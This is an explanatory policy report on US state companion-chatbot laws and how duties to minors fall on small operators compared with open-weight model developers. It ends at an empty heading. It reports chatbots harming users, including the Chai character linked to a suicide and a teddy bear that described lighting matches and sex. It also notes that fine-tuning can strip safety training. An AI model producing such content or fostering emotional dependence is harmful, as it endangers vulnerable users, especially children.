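# Youth-Protection Duties for Open-Weight Models and Small Deployers

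## From published weights to a chatbot a child can use

Youth-protection duties for chatbots are legal obligations to protect users under 18 from harms such as sexual conversation, encouragement of self-harm and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Most US state laws that impose these duties put them on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to the public. Choosing the operator is straightforward when one company trains the model, runs it and releases the app under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But a small firm, or one person in their spare time, can also take a model that someone else trained, change how it behaves, rent a server to run it and offer the result to the public. The chatbot then depends on several organisations, some of which do not know about each other.

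A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a piece of text into a reply. A long and expensive training process sets these numbers. A small model may have a few billion of them and a very large one a trillion. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the file, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. People often call these models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects that the term overstates how open they are, since many developers keep back the training data or the full code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can still alter it, which matters more for child safety.

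The download usually comes with a licence, a legal text that sets conditions on how people may use the model and may forbid particular uses. These conditions are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence prohibited it. A clause against companion apps for children would also be hard to enforce, and the violators would be much smaller and less visible.

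### The supply in 2026

Open-weight models are plentiful and cheap. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen family, which passed 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Alibaba says that other people have made more than 300,000 derivatives, or altered versions, of its models. Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, counts 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. The gap is probably due to different definitions of a derivative. Earlier in the year, Hugging Face (2026) itself counted 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

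Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but they do show how concentrated demand is. Public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to theCUBE Research. A regulator could therefore cover the popular base models with a manageable list, but covering every altered version would mean millions of entries, most of them rarely downloaded. Independent developers alter models too, and Hugging Face found that their share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

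OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from apps and individuals to several hundred open and closed models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, measured in tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). Roleplay made up roughly 52% of the open-model share, which the paper attributes to open models being easier to customise for characters and less restricted by content filters. The roleplay category is broad, covering adult content and fantasy games as well as chat with a character. The roleplay figure rests on automatic labels for a small sample of requests on one platform, and the data don't include users' ages. Still, character chat is the kind of product the new laws are meant to cover.

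### One model, link by link

Take an imaginary app in which teenagers chat with Leo, a wisecracking space pilot.

Leo begins with a model developer, which trains a base model, usually adds safety training so that the model declines some requests, and publishes the weights. After that, the developer receives none of the messages that Leo's users write and has no reason to know that Leo exists. It can release a safer version, but it cannot make anyone install it or recall the old one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by a large international panel, contrasts this with closed models, whose hosts can roll out a fix to every user at once.

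Then someone turns the base model into Leo by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case dialogue in the pilot's voice. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can remove the developer's safety training, sometimes without the fine-tuner intending it. The fine-tuner fully controls its own copy but, like the developer, loses control of any copy it gives away.

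The AI Incident Database's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), a copy of a report by the news site Vice, describes a precedent for this step. The makers of the app Chai started from GPT-J, an open model by the research group EleutherAI, and fine-tuned it over several rounds. An adult user, a Belgian man, died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a Chai character called Eliza. One of Chai's founders said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had done the work of making the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging". This is an unusually clear statement of where a company thought its responsibility began, but it comes from a single case in which the same firm fine-tuned the model and operated the app, so the fine-tuner and the operator could hardly blame each other.

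Leo's fine-tuner uploads the weights to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores model files for download. The hub can see who uploaded the file and, to some extent, who downloads it, but it has no contact with Leo's users. It can take the file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a serious obstacle for casual users but a minor one for determined users, since copies may exist on other sites and private disks.

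Running a model takes expensive hardware, so the small firm that wants to offer Leo will probably pay a hosting company to do it. Every message a teenager sends then passes through the host's machines. In principle the host could read them all, but its customer is the firm, and it mainly knows about the firm's account. For example, OpenRouter, which sits between apps and hosts, records the time of each request, the model, the number of tokens and the customer's billing country. For customers who agree in return for a discount, it also sorts a sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses into topics. A host can refuse to run Leo or add its own checks, but the firm can then take the same weights to a competitor. OpenRouter alone listed more than 60 providers in 2025.

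The small firm is the operator, and it is best placed to see who is using the chatbot and how. It holds the accounts and the chat history, and it can ask users their age. It also has two tools that don't change the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the firm places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It describes who Leo is, how Leo talks and which subjects to avoid. A filter separately checks what goes into the model or comes out of it, and blocks or flags some messages. A filter that is itself a model is called a guard model. Both tools can fall short. After the Belgian man's death, Chai added a crisis message under risky exchanges, but Vice's reporters could still get detailed harmful answers from the app. The firm can also replace the model or shut Leo down.

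The last link is the app store. It knows the account holder, may know roughly how old that person is, and can remove the app, though not the firm's website. It does not see what Leo writes. Some lawmakers want to use what the store knows about age. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* explains that Adam's Law, a 2026 California bill, relies on an age signal, which is an age bracket that the operating system or app store passes to the app. An earlier state law, AB 1043, requires the signal.

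Few real chains have exactly these six links. Companies often hold several roles at once, and one firm may buy a part that another makes itself. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations in some 13,000 public documents, and they list fragmented responsibility and liability among their reasons for mapping the chain. Their search began from 36 large model providers, so the map covers big companies most thoroughly and probably covers small deployers, meaning operators with few staff, few users or little revenue, least thoroughly.

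### Closed models and home computers

The firm could instead have built Leo on a closed model. It would then pay for access through an API, an interface that lets its software send requests to the model, and the weights would stay on the developer's servers. A teenager could also skip the firm, download the published weights and run Leo at home.

| | Open-weight model in a small firm's app | Closed model through a paid interface | Open-weight model on a home computer |
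|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the conversation | The firm, and in principle its host | The firm, and in principle the model developer | Nobody outside the home |
| Who can change the model | Anyone with a copy, for that copy | The developer, which may let customers fine-tune it on its own servers | The teenager |
| Who can cut the chatbot off | The firm or its host; the app store can remove the app | The firm or the developer; the app store can remove the app | Someone in the home |

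The AI teddy bear Kumma shows both the power of a closed developer and its limits. The bear, made by the Singapore toymaker FoloToy, ran on an OpenAI model. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), the consumer group PIRG reported in November 2025 that the bear had told researchers how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sex, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. In a statement published in FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its rules against endangering minors bind every developer who uses its interface and that it monitors and enforces them. A publisher of open weights could not have cut off FoloToy's access. Yet the bear left the market only briefly, and AFP later found FoloToy's website advertising a chatbot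 from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

Suspension also comes late. PIRG afterwards tried signing up as a developer with several AI companies, and Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then made a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and intervene, but may not do so before a watchdog group contacts it.

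Once a model has been downloaded to a home computer, it can run without an internet connection, and the developer and the hub have no further contact with it. A teenager who runs it there is host, operator and user in one person, so there is no separate operator to suspend, and a law about those who offer chatbots to the public does not apply to anyone. Some people already use companions this way. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of companion platforms, reports that two interviewees with technical skill had turned to local models because of worries about privacy. The number of minors who do so is unknown, and the usual sources cannot supply it because, as Aubakirova and colleagues note, small models are the ones people most often run themselves, and no central service can observe this use.

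### How the laws came about

The present wave of laws grew out of the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots from two companies, Character.AI and OpenAI. Megan Garcia brought what she called the first US wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide, after her 14-year-old son Sewell spent his last months in a virtual romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes the cases that followed, over the deaths of Juliana Peralta, 13, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, and Amaurie Lacey, 17, who had used ChatGPT. Garcia and Adam's father testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In California, SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots (chatbots able to meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations), had been pending since January 2025. According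 to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, it drew wider attention after Adam's death and press reports that internal Meta documents described "romantic" chats with children. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) listed it among the bills signed in October 2025. Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI's parent company and Google, but new suits and bills kept coming. California's legislature passed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4. In Congress, the GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots, and the CHATBOT Act would give parents control over their children's accounts.

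None of the companies in these suits was a small deployer. OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT, ran it and, according to the Raine family's complaint, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content as they came in. One company could see the danger, change the model and end the session, and the family knew whom to sue. With Leo, those abilities are split among different parties. The firm that reads the conversation did not train the model, and the model's developer cannot see the child. The host handles every message but knows only the firm's account, while the app store may know the child's age but never sees a message. Which of these parties should owe a duty to the child?

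## What the state laws require of chatbot operators

By 1 September 2026, twelve states had placed duties on companion chatbot operators (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. On 10 September, California's governor signed Adam's Law (SB 1119), which is much more detailed than the state's first law.

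All twelve states require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm that refers them to a crisis service. These rules protect adults as well as children. New York and Rhode Island go no further, while the other ten states add duties toward minors. Typically the operator must take reasonable measures to block sexual content, avoid rewards that keep a child chatting, prevent emotional manipulation and give parents some control.

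The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Seven states cover only chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, unless an exemption applies.

### Nebraska, California and Colorado side by side

The chatbot part of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) takes up about two pages of an act that also sets rules on who owns farm data. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is about the same length but covers only companion chatbots. Adam's Law (enacted text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and replaces its duties toward children with a far longer list.

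Colorado's act, signed on 29 May 2026, combines Nebraska's broad scope with a duty to estimate users' ages, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The summary lists no penalty, so the penalty figure in the table comes from Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), a press release by a group that supported the bill.

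| | Nebraska, LB 525 | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | Colorado, HB 26-1263 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is an operator | Anyone who makes a covered chatbot available to the public. App stores and search engines do not count merely for giving access | Anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state | Anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, except colleges and employers in some cases | Anyone who develops a covered chatbot and makes it public, or who offers one to a consumer |
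| Main exemptions | Tools for developers or researchers, narrow-topic chatbots, business tools, customer service, voice assistants, chat features inside other software | Customer service and business tools, video game characters that keep to the game, simple voice assistants | As SB 243 | Include narrow-topic chatbots, business tools and video game characters that keep to the game |
| When duties to minors apply | The operator has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty that the user is under 18 | The operator knows the user is a minor | The operator must determine age or protect everyone | The operator must estimate age, and owes the duties to users it knows are minors |
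| Main duties to minors | AI disclosure, no unpredictable rewards, measures against sexual content, romance and simulated dependence, account tools | AI disclosure, a break reminder every three hours, measures against sexual content | Risk assessment, crisis protocol, time limits, memory off by default, parental controls, 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour to prevent | AI disclosure, no rewards for engagement, measures against sexual content and simulated dependence, account tools |
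| Penalties | At least $1,000 per violation, at most $500,000 per operator | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; actual damages in private suits | $20,000 per violation with no overall cap, according to Healthier Colorado |
| Who may sue | The Attorney General | Anyone whom a violation injures | Public prosecutors, and children harmed by certain violations or their parents | The Attorney General enforces the act |
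| Start | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 for the age rule, 1 July 2027 for most duties | 1 January 2027 |

Neither Nebraska nor California exempts an operator for being small or charging nothing, except in one audit rule in Adam's Law. Nebraska defines a person as a human being or a legal entity, so a hobbyist who puts a chatbot online can be an operator.

The other nine states vary on the same themes.

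| State | Chatbots covered | Extra duties to minors | What sets the law apart | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Those that sustain a relationship | No | The protections are the same at every age | In force |
| Hawaii | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes | No exemption for business or narrow-purpose chatbots | In force |
| Connecticut | Any that simulate conversation | Yes | Bars offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably "capable of" listed harms | 2027 |
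| Georgia | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes | Requires age estimation in some cases | 2027 |
| Idaho and Iowa | Any that simulate conversation | Yes | Scope close to Nebraska's | 2027 |
| Oregon | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes | Further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user stays at risk after a referral | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Those that sustain a relationship | No | The protections are the same at every age | 2027 |
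| Washington | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes | Chatbots may not claim to be human to any user, adult or child | 2027 |

### How sure the operator must be of a user's age

The knowledge standard sets how sure an operator must be that a user is a minor before the duties toward minors apply. Tobey and colleagues found that in most of the twelve states, the duties apply if the operator knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. A girl who tells the chatbot that she is in eighth grade has probably given the operator reason to know. Her message may even meet Nebraska's stricter test of "reasonable certainty" if a filter or someone at the firm picks it up. But an operator that never asks for a birth date and never reads its logs may learn very little about its users' ages and so have few duties toward minors, which gives firms a reason not to check.

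From 1 January 2027, Adam's Law requires operators to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an app operator would mostly rely on the age signal from the operating system or app store. If no signal settles the user's age, as will often happen on a website, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The state's Attorney General proposed regulations under that law in May 2026 and is due to finish them by the end of the year. As proposed, they would let companies estimate age from a face, check a government ID or use a cryptographic proof of age. A user's own statement would not be enough.

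Applying the protections for children to every user is simpler to build but changes the product. The operator would have to limit every user to one hour per session and two hours a day, switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest. It could lift the time limits for an adult only if it had actual knowledge that the user was not a child, so it would again have to check ages.

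Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages using commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. The Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would bar operators from relying solely on what users say about their age and from making government ID the only option. Operators would also have to revise an estimate when new evidence appeared, such as repeated talk about high school, and could not treat an inconclusive result as proof that a user was an adult. The department would consider an operator's size and finances when judging whether its method was reasonable. Georgia also requires age estimation, but only in proportion to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

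Colorado's second draft of its rules, dated 6 October, kept the start date of 1 January 2027, although businesses had asked for more time. The Attorney General's office offered instead to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise does not bind anyone later and leaves "egregious" undefined. The letter asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

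Small operators may draw little attention. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), the legislature's estimate of the act's cost to the state, projects minimal extra work for the Department of Law and no new staff. Still, one serious complaint about one app could start a case.

### What Adam's Law requires for children

Under Adam's Law, an operator that determines users' ages and keeps children out has few other duties, though it must publish a description of how it checks ages. The law's long list of duties applies to operators that let children in, mostly from 1 July 2027.

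Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, such an operator must assess the risks to children. The assessment covers foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must then reduce the risks it finds and publish a child safety policy. If a child seems about to attempt suicide or self-harm, the operator's crisis protocol must require it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

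Only a parent can change the default limits on time, memory and push notifications. The memory limit is looser for users aged 16 and 17, who may return to a saved conversation if the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. If no parent account is linked, the defaults stay on.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour by the chatbot. Other states' laws also cover some of these, such as encouraging self-harm or sending sexual material. Others are close to what companion apps sell: simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering excessively. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, one bad reply does not by itself prove a violation.

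Operators may not sell children's personal information or use what a child says in a chat to target advertising. After a serious self-harm incident, they must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. By 2028 they must test whether a sample of children and parents can find and use the safety features, and they must repeat the test every two years. Independent audits begin by 2029, but operators with gross revenue under $500 million, which will include nearly every small deployer, are exempt until 2032.

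When Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the three-hour break reminder and the measures against sexual content. Most of the replacements start six months later. On a plain reading, California operators will therefore owe children fewer specific duties in the first half of 2027 than in 2026. SB 243's general rules, including its suicide protocol, continue throughout.

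Families' right to sue also changes. Under SB 243, anyone injured can claim at least $1,000 per violation, and this remains true for the duties that survive. A child suing under Adam's Law must show actual harm, meaning serious emotional distress or a financial loss of more than $1,000. The law sets no minimum award, and only public prosecutors can seek large penalties.

### A two-person company

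Suppose a two-person firm runs Leo, a chatbot fine-tuned to play a space pilot, on a rented server, and 500 of its 8,000 users are minors.

The two of them are the operator in all three states because they offer Leo to the public. The base model's developer does not offer Leo to anyone, and Nebraska's law also includes a shield for developers. The host runs the model but sells its service to the firm. Nebraska's law expressly excludes app stores and search engines that merely provide access, but it does not mention hosts. A host that only rents out computing power would probably fall outside the definition of an operator, though a court might have to decide that.

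Leo is also clearly a covered chatbot, and no exemption applies to it. Its whole purpose is conversation, anyone can sign up, and as a role-play companion it is meant to keep a relationship going.

If Leo has users in California, the state already requires the firm to publish and follow a suicide-prevention protocol, warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and tell users that Leo is an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. If the firm knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that Leo is an AI, send break reminders, and guard against sexual content.

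From 1 January 2027, Colorado's act requires the firm to estimate the ages of all its Colorado users, including adults. For users it knows are minors, the firm must take technically feasible measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. The August draft lists the factors the state would consider in judging feasibility, including whether an alternative, such as not offering the chatbot at all, could have reduced the risk. California's age rule also starts on 1 January 2027.

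On 1 July 2027, Nebraska's law and most of Adam's Law take effect, and SB 243's annual reporting on crisis referrals begins. Colorado's first annual report is due by the same date. Under the August draft, a firm with 8,000 users would fall in the smallest size tier, for operators with fewer than 500,000 monthly users, but its report would need the same contents as those of larger operators. These include the number of crisis referrals, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that an evidence-based method confirms as involving real risk. The draft also has the July 2027 report cover all of 2027, although the year will be only half over.

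For a two-person firm, the cheapest way to comply in California is probably to check ages and exclude minors. The firm would lose 500 users, about 6% of the total, and would have only one page to publish. Colorado would still require it to estimate users' ages, but it would have few minors left to protect if it turned away every user it found to be a minor.

### What violations could cost

At one violation per minor, the penalties would be very large for a firm of this size if all 500 minors lived in the same state. More realistically, the minors would be spread across the country in proportion to population, with about 3 in Nebraska, 58 in California and 9 in Colorado.

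| | All 500 minors in the state | 500 minors spread across the US |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | $500,000 | At least $3,000 |
| California, negligent violations | Up to $2.5 million | Up to $290,000 |
| California, intentional violations | Up to $7.5 million | Up to $870,000 |
| Colorado, at Healthier Colorado's figure | $10 million | $180,000 |

Nebraska's $500,000 is the smallest total in the first column but the hardest to reduce. The state sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation, so at 500 violations the minimum equals the cap and a court could not award less. California sets only maximums, so a judge could award far less against a firm that made an honest mistake. For comparison, if all 8,000 of Leo's users paid $5 a month, the firm would take in $480,000 a year.

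Two uncertainties make the Nebraska figure less alarming. The act does not define what counts as one violation. If the firm forgot to show one disclaimer to 500 minors, that might count as 500 violations, with a minimum penalty of $500,000, or as one, with a minimum of $1,000. The duties in question also apply only to minors whose age the firm knows or is reasonably certain of, so a firm that never asked could argue that it had no such users. California's law is clearer because it counts each affected child separately for each violation. A firm that negligently broke two rules for the same 58 children could owe up to $580,000.

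These sums exclude private suits. Under SB 243, which will apply until the end of 2026, 500 injured minors could claim at least $500,000 in total for one violation each, but each minor would have to show an injury.

### Weights, demos and local chat programs

Someone who publishes an open-weight model may never offer a finished product like Leo. They may only post the weights for download. They may also add a hosted demo, where visitors can chat with the model on a website, or give away a local chat program, which runs a downloaded model on the user's own computer.

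A page that offers model weights for download is probably outside all of these laws. Nebraska's law covers an application, web interface or computer program, and a weights file does nothing until a program loads it. Nebraska also exempts tools designed and marketed mainly for developers or researchers. In California, a companion chatbot must have a natural language interface, which a weights file lacks. Colorado is the least certain case, because its August draft defined making a chatbot service publicly available to include offering it to a third party "through sale, licensing, or other means", which might include licensing open weights. The draft still requires a conversational service, so it should not cover a base model released on its own. A developer who released a ready-made companion character, packaged with the software to run it, would be more likely to be covered.

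Hosted demos are harder to classify. In Nebraska, a demo on a model hub, aimed at developers deciding whether to use the model, probably falls under the exemption for developer tools, but the same demo advertised to fans of Leo probably doesn't. Nebraska's duties toward minors also apply only to account holders, meaning people with an account or profile, so the operator of a demo that requires no sign-up would owe only the general duties, such as the suicide protocol. Coverage in California depends on whether the demo can sustain a relationship, and one that retains nothing after the visitor closes the page arguably can't.

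Colorado would be the strictest state for a demo. The August draft expressly covers free services with or without a sign-up, and the act requires operators to estimate the age of users as well as account holders. A student who put up a free demo of a chatty character could therefore have to estimate the age of every visitor from Colorado. The exemption for chatbots that deal with a "narrow and discrete topic" is unlikely to cover open-ended conversation, though the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) asked the state to clarify the phrase. NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, wants the rules to exclude general-purpose productivity tools and coding or technical assistants. That would exempt many demos, but not one built around a companion.

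A local chat program that comes with Leo built in is a computer program open to the public, so it falls within Nebraska's definition unless it is mainly for developers. It is less clear whether the definition covers a general program into which users load any model they like. In California, SB 243 covers whoever offers a platform that allows people to engage with companion chatbots, and a general program might be such a platform. Adam's Law covers whoever makes a companion chatbot available, a description that is a weaker fit for a program with no characters of its own.

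Even where a law covers a local program, its maker could carry out only some of the duties. It could build in AI notices, crisis messages and a one-hour limit, though a skilled user could remove them. It could not count crisis referrals for an annual report unless the program sent it information about private conversations. None of these laws has a separate rule for software that runs where its maker cannot monitor it. Hawaii's law also has no exemptions for business or narrow-purpose chatbots, which leaves publishers fewer exemptions to rely on.

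### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Congress can do this by statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do it under powers Congress has given it. A president cannot do it by executive order alone.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws therefore worked indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. It also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would pre-empt conflicting state laws but leave state child-safety laws alone. That exception applies to the proposal to Congress and does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

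By July 2026 the FTC had issued a proposed policy statement, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) discusses alongside Colorado's decision to replace its 2024 AI law with a lighter one on automated decisions. The chatbot act is separate from that law. The FTC's theory about truthful outputs would also fit most chatbot duties poorly, since requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI makes its output more truthful.

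A federal statute on chatbots could have more effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (June 2026), a bill, has disclosure rules and a ban on rewards that closely match Nebraska's. If Congress passed a bill like it as the only standard, operators in California and Colorado would no longer have to determine or estimate users' ages under state law. If Congress made it a minimum instead, the stricter state laws would remain in force. The GUARD Act, with its outright ban for minors, would go further than any of the state laws.

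Until Congress acts, operators have to plan for the state laws. Colorado went ahead with its rules, and its Attorney General scheduled a public hearing for 26 October 2026, about two months before the act's duties begin (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

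## The case for holding only the operator responsible

All twelve state laws regulate whoever offers the chatbot to the public, whatever model it runs on, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Chatbot laws*. A legislature could treat that as a starting point and add duties for other companies later. On a stronger view, the operator should be the only responsible party, and the law should expressly protect the model's developer. Nebraska and Idaho have written clauses to that effect.

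### The argument from control

The argument's first premise is that a duty should fall on someone who can carry it out. The two-person firm behind Leo chose the persona, sees the conversations, can learn users' ages and keeps the subscription money. The developer of the base model has no contact with Leo's users and cannot recall the weights it published.

The duties in the laws fit the operator's role. Nebraska's act requires AI notices, account tools and crisis referrals, which need a screen, an account or a live conversation. A developer that only publishes weights has none of these. The act's definition of a minor also depends on what the operator knows about a particular user. To comply, the developer would have to run the chatbot itself.

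The duty to prevent sexual content is less clearly the operator's alone, because a developer can train a model to refuse sexual roleplay. But the operator can choose a model that refuses, add a filter, and avoid fine-tuning that removes the refusals. On this view, the last party to change the product should be responsible for its condition when it reaches a child. One of Chai's founders accepted much the same reasoning after the Belgian man's death.

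Holding one party responsible also makes enforcement simpler, because a parent or an attorney general knows whom to pursue and the operator cannot defend itself by blaming the base model. Operators that bear full liability also have a reason to pick a good model, which should put pressure on developers without any law naming them.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument. The developer of a closed model can lose paying customers to a safer model, but a developer that gives its weights away loses no sale when a firm switches.

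### Nebraska's developer shield

A developer shield is a clause that exempts a model developer from liability for violations by a third party that uses its model. Nebraska's version began in *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), which Senator Eliot Bostar introduced in the Nebraska Legislature on 21 January. The bill defined an operator as a person who "develops and makes available" a chatbot to the public. Its shield protected the developer of an AI model from liability for violations by a system that a third party had developed to provide a chatbot service "for such developer".

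The Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee heard the bill on 9 February and advanced it by 8 votes to 0 with an amendment. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists seven changes. One strengthened the law by removing the words "develops and" from the definition of an operator. With those words in place, a firm that put someone else's finished chatbot online could have argued that it was not an operator because it had not developed anything. Two other changes narrowed the shield to conversational systems and replaced "third party" with "third party operator", but none of the seven changed the closing words.

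The bill then stalled. In March, *Six states, one playbook*, an article on the AI policy site Transformer, compared six similar chatbot bills and judged Nebraska's the only one likely to die in committee. A few weeks later the legislature passed the bill's text as part of LB 525, the farm-data act, whose sponsor, Senator Mike Jacobson, chaired the committee that had heard Bostar's bill. The governor signed LB 525 on 14 April. The shield in section 18(4) still ends with the words "for such developer".

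Those three words may defeat the clause's purpose. The only developer mentioned in the sentence is the model's developer, so read literally, the shield covers a chatbot that an outside operator builds to provide a service for that developer. This would fit a contractor that Google hired to build and run a chatbot, but not Leo, whose makers work for themselves and have never spoken to the base model's developer. The clause would then protect a company that commissioned a chatbot but not one that only published a model file, which is the reverse of what the argument from control supports.

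The committee understood the clause differently. Its statement describes a safe harbour for original developers when third parties use their technology to build systems that break the act. The clause also shows signs of careless drafting, since it omits "Safety" from the act's name, calling it the "Conversational Artificial Intelligence Act", and that error also survived from January to April. Courts usually start from the plain words and turn to legislative history when the words are ambiguous. A court might find these words ambiguous because the literal result is so odd, but a developer cannot be sure of that.

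Idaho's legislature avoided the problem. *Senate Bill No. 1297* (Idaho Legislature, 2026) contained almost the same sentence as Nebraska's bill but without the last three words. *Senate Bill No. 1297, As Amended* (Idaho Legislature, 2026) then tied the shield to who offers the chatbot instead of who built it, and the state code (Idaho Legislature, 2026) has the amended wording.

| Version | Who is an operator | Which chatbots the shield covers | Ends "for such developer" |
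|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, LB 1185 as introduced | Whoever develops and makes available a chatbot | Those a third party developed | Yes |
| Nebraska, LB 1185 after committee | Whoever makes one available | Those a third-party operator developed | Yes |
| Nebraska, LB 525 as enacted | Whoever makes one available | Those a third-party operator developed | Yes |
| Idaho, SB 1297 as introduced | Whoever develops and makes available a chatbot | Those a third party developed | No |
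| Idaho, SB 1297 as enacted | Whoever makes one available | Those a third-party operator makes available | No |

The difference between building a system and offering it matters when different people do each. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Leo and uploads the weights, and an unrelated firm puts Leo online. Nebraska's clause protects a model's developer only if the operator developed the system, and this operator did not. Idaho's clause requires only that the operator made the system available, so it protects the developer of the base model. It probably protects the hobbyist too, even one who trained Leo to flirt with teenagers, since neither act defines "developer". Neither clause requires a developer to test its model, add safety training or warn anyone about known weaknesses in order to qualify.

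### States without a shield

California's SB 243 has no developer shield. Comparisons of the state laws tend to leave out such shields. For example, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) compares bills on 19 features, and developer shields are not among them.

A law that puts duties on operators and doesn't mention people who only publish weights protects those publishers nearly as well as a shield would, because the state has nothing to enforce against them. A weights publisher in Nebraska would lose little if a court read the state's shield literally, because the Attorney General can sue only an operator.

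A shield matters more if a prosecutor argues that a publisher is an operator. The prosecutor might claim that someone who releases a ready-made character makes the chatbot available, even though other people host it. In Idaho the publisher could point to the shield, but in a state without one it could argue only from the definition of an operator. Such a dispute is most likely in Colorado because of the licensing language in the August draft of its rules.

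A developer may still have duties under other laws, whether a chatbot act shields developers or doesn't mention them. Both shields provide only that the chatbot act itself creates no liability, so a family could still bring a product liability claim. Idaho makes such claims harder in another way, because its act may not be used "to support a private right of action under any other law". This would probably stop a family from relying on a violation of the act in its own lawsuit.

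Several exclusions together can leave nobody responsible. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A*, which has not become law, would make companies liable for what their chatbots tell users. It covers only organisations with more than 20 employees and excludes third-party developers that license their technology to those organisations. Leo's firm would be too small, and the bill would probably not cover the developer of the base model.

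### The GUARD Act

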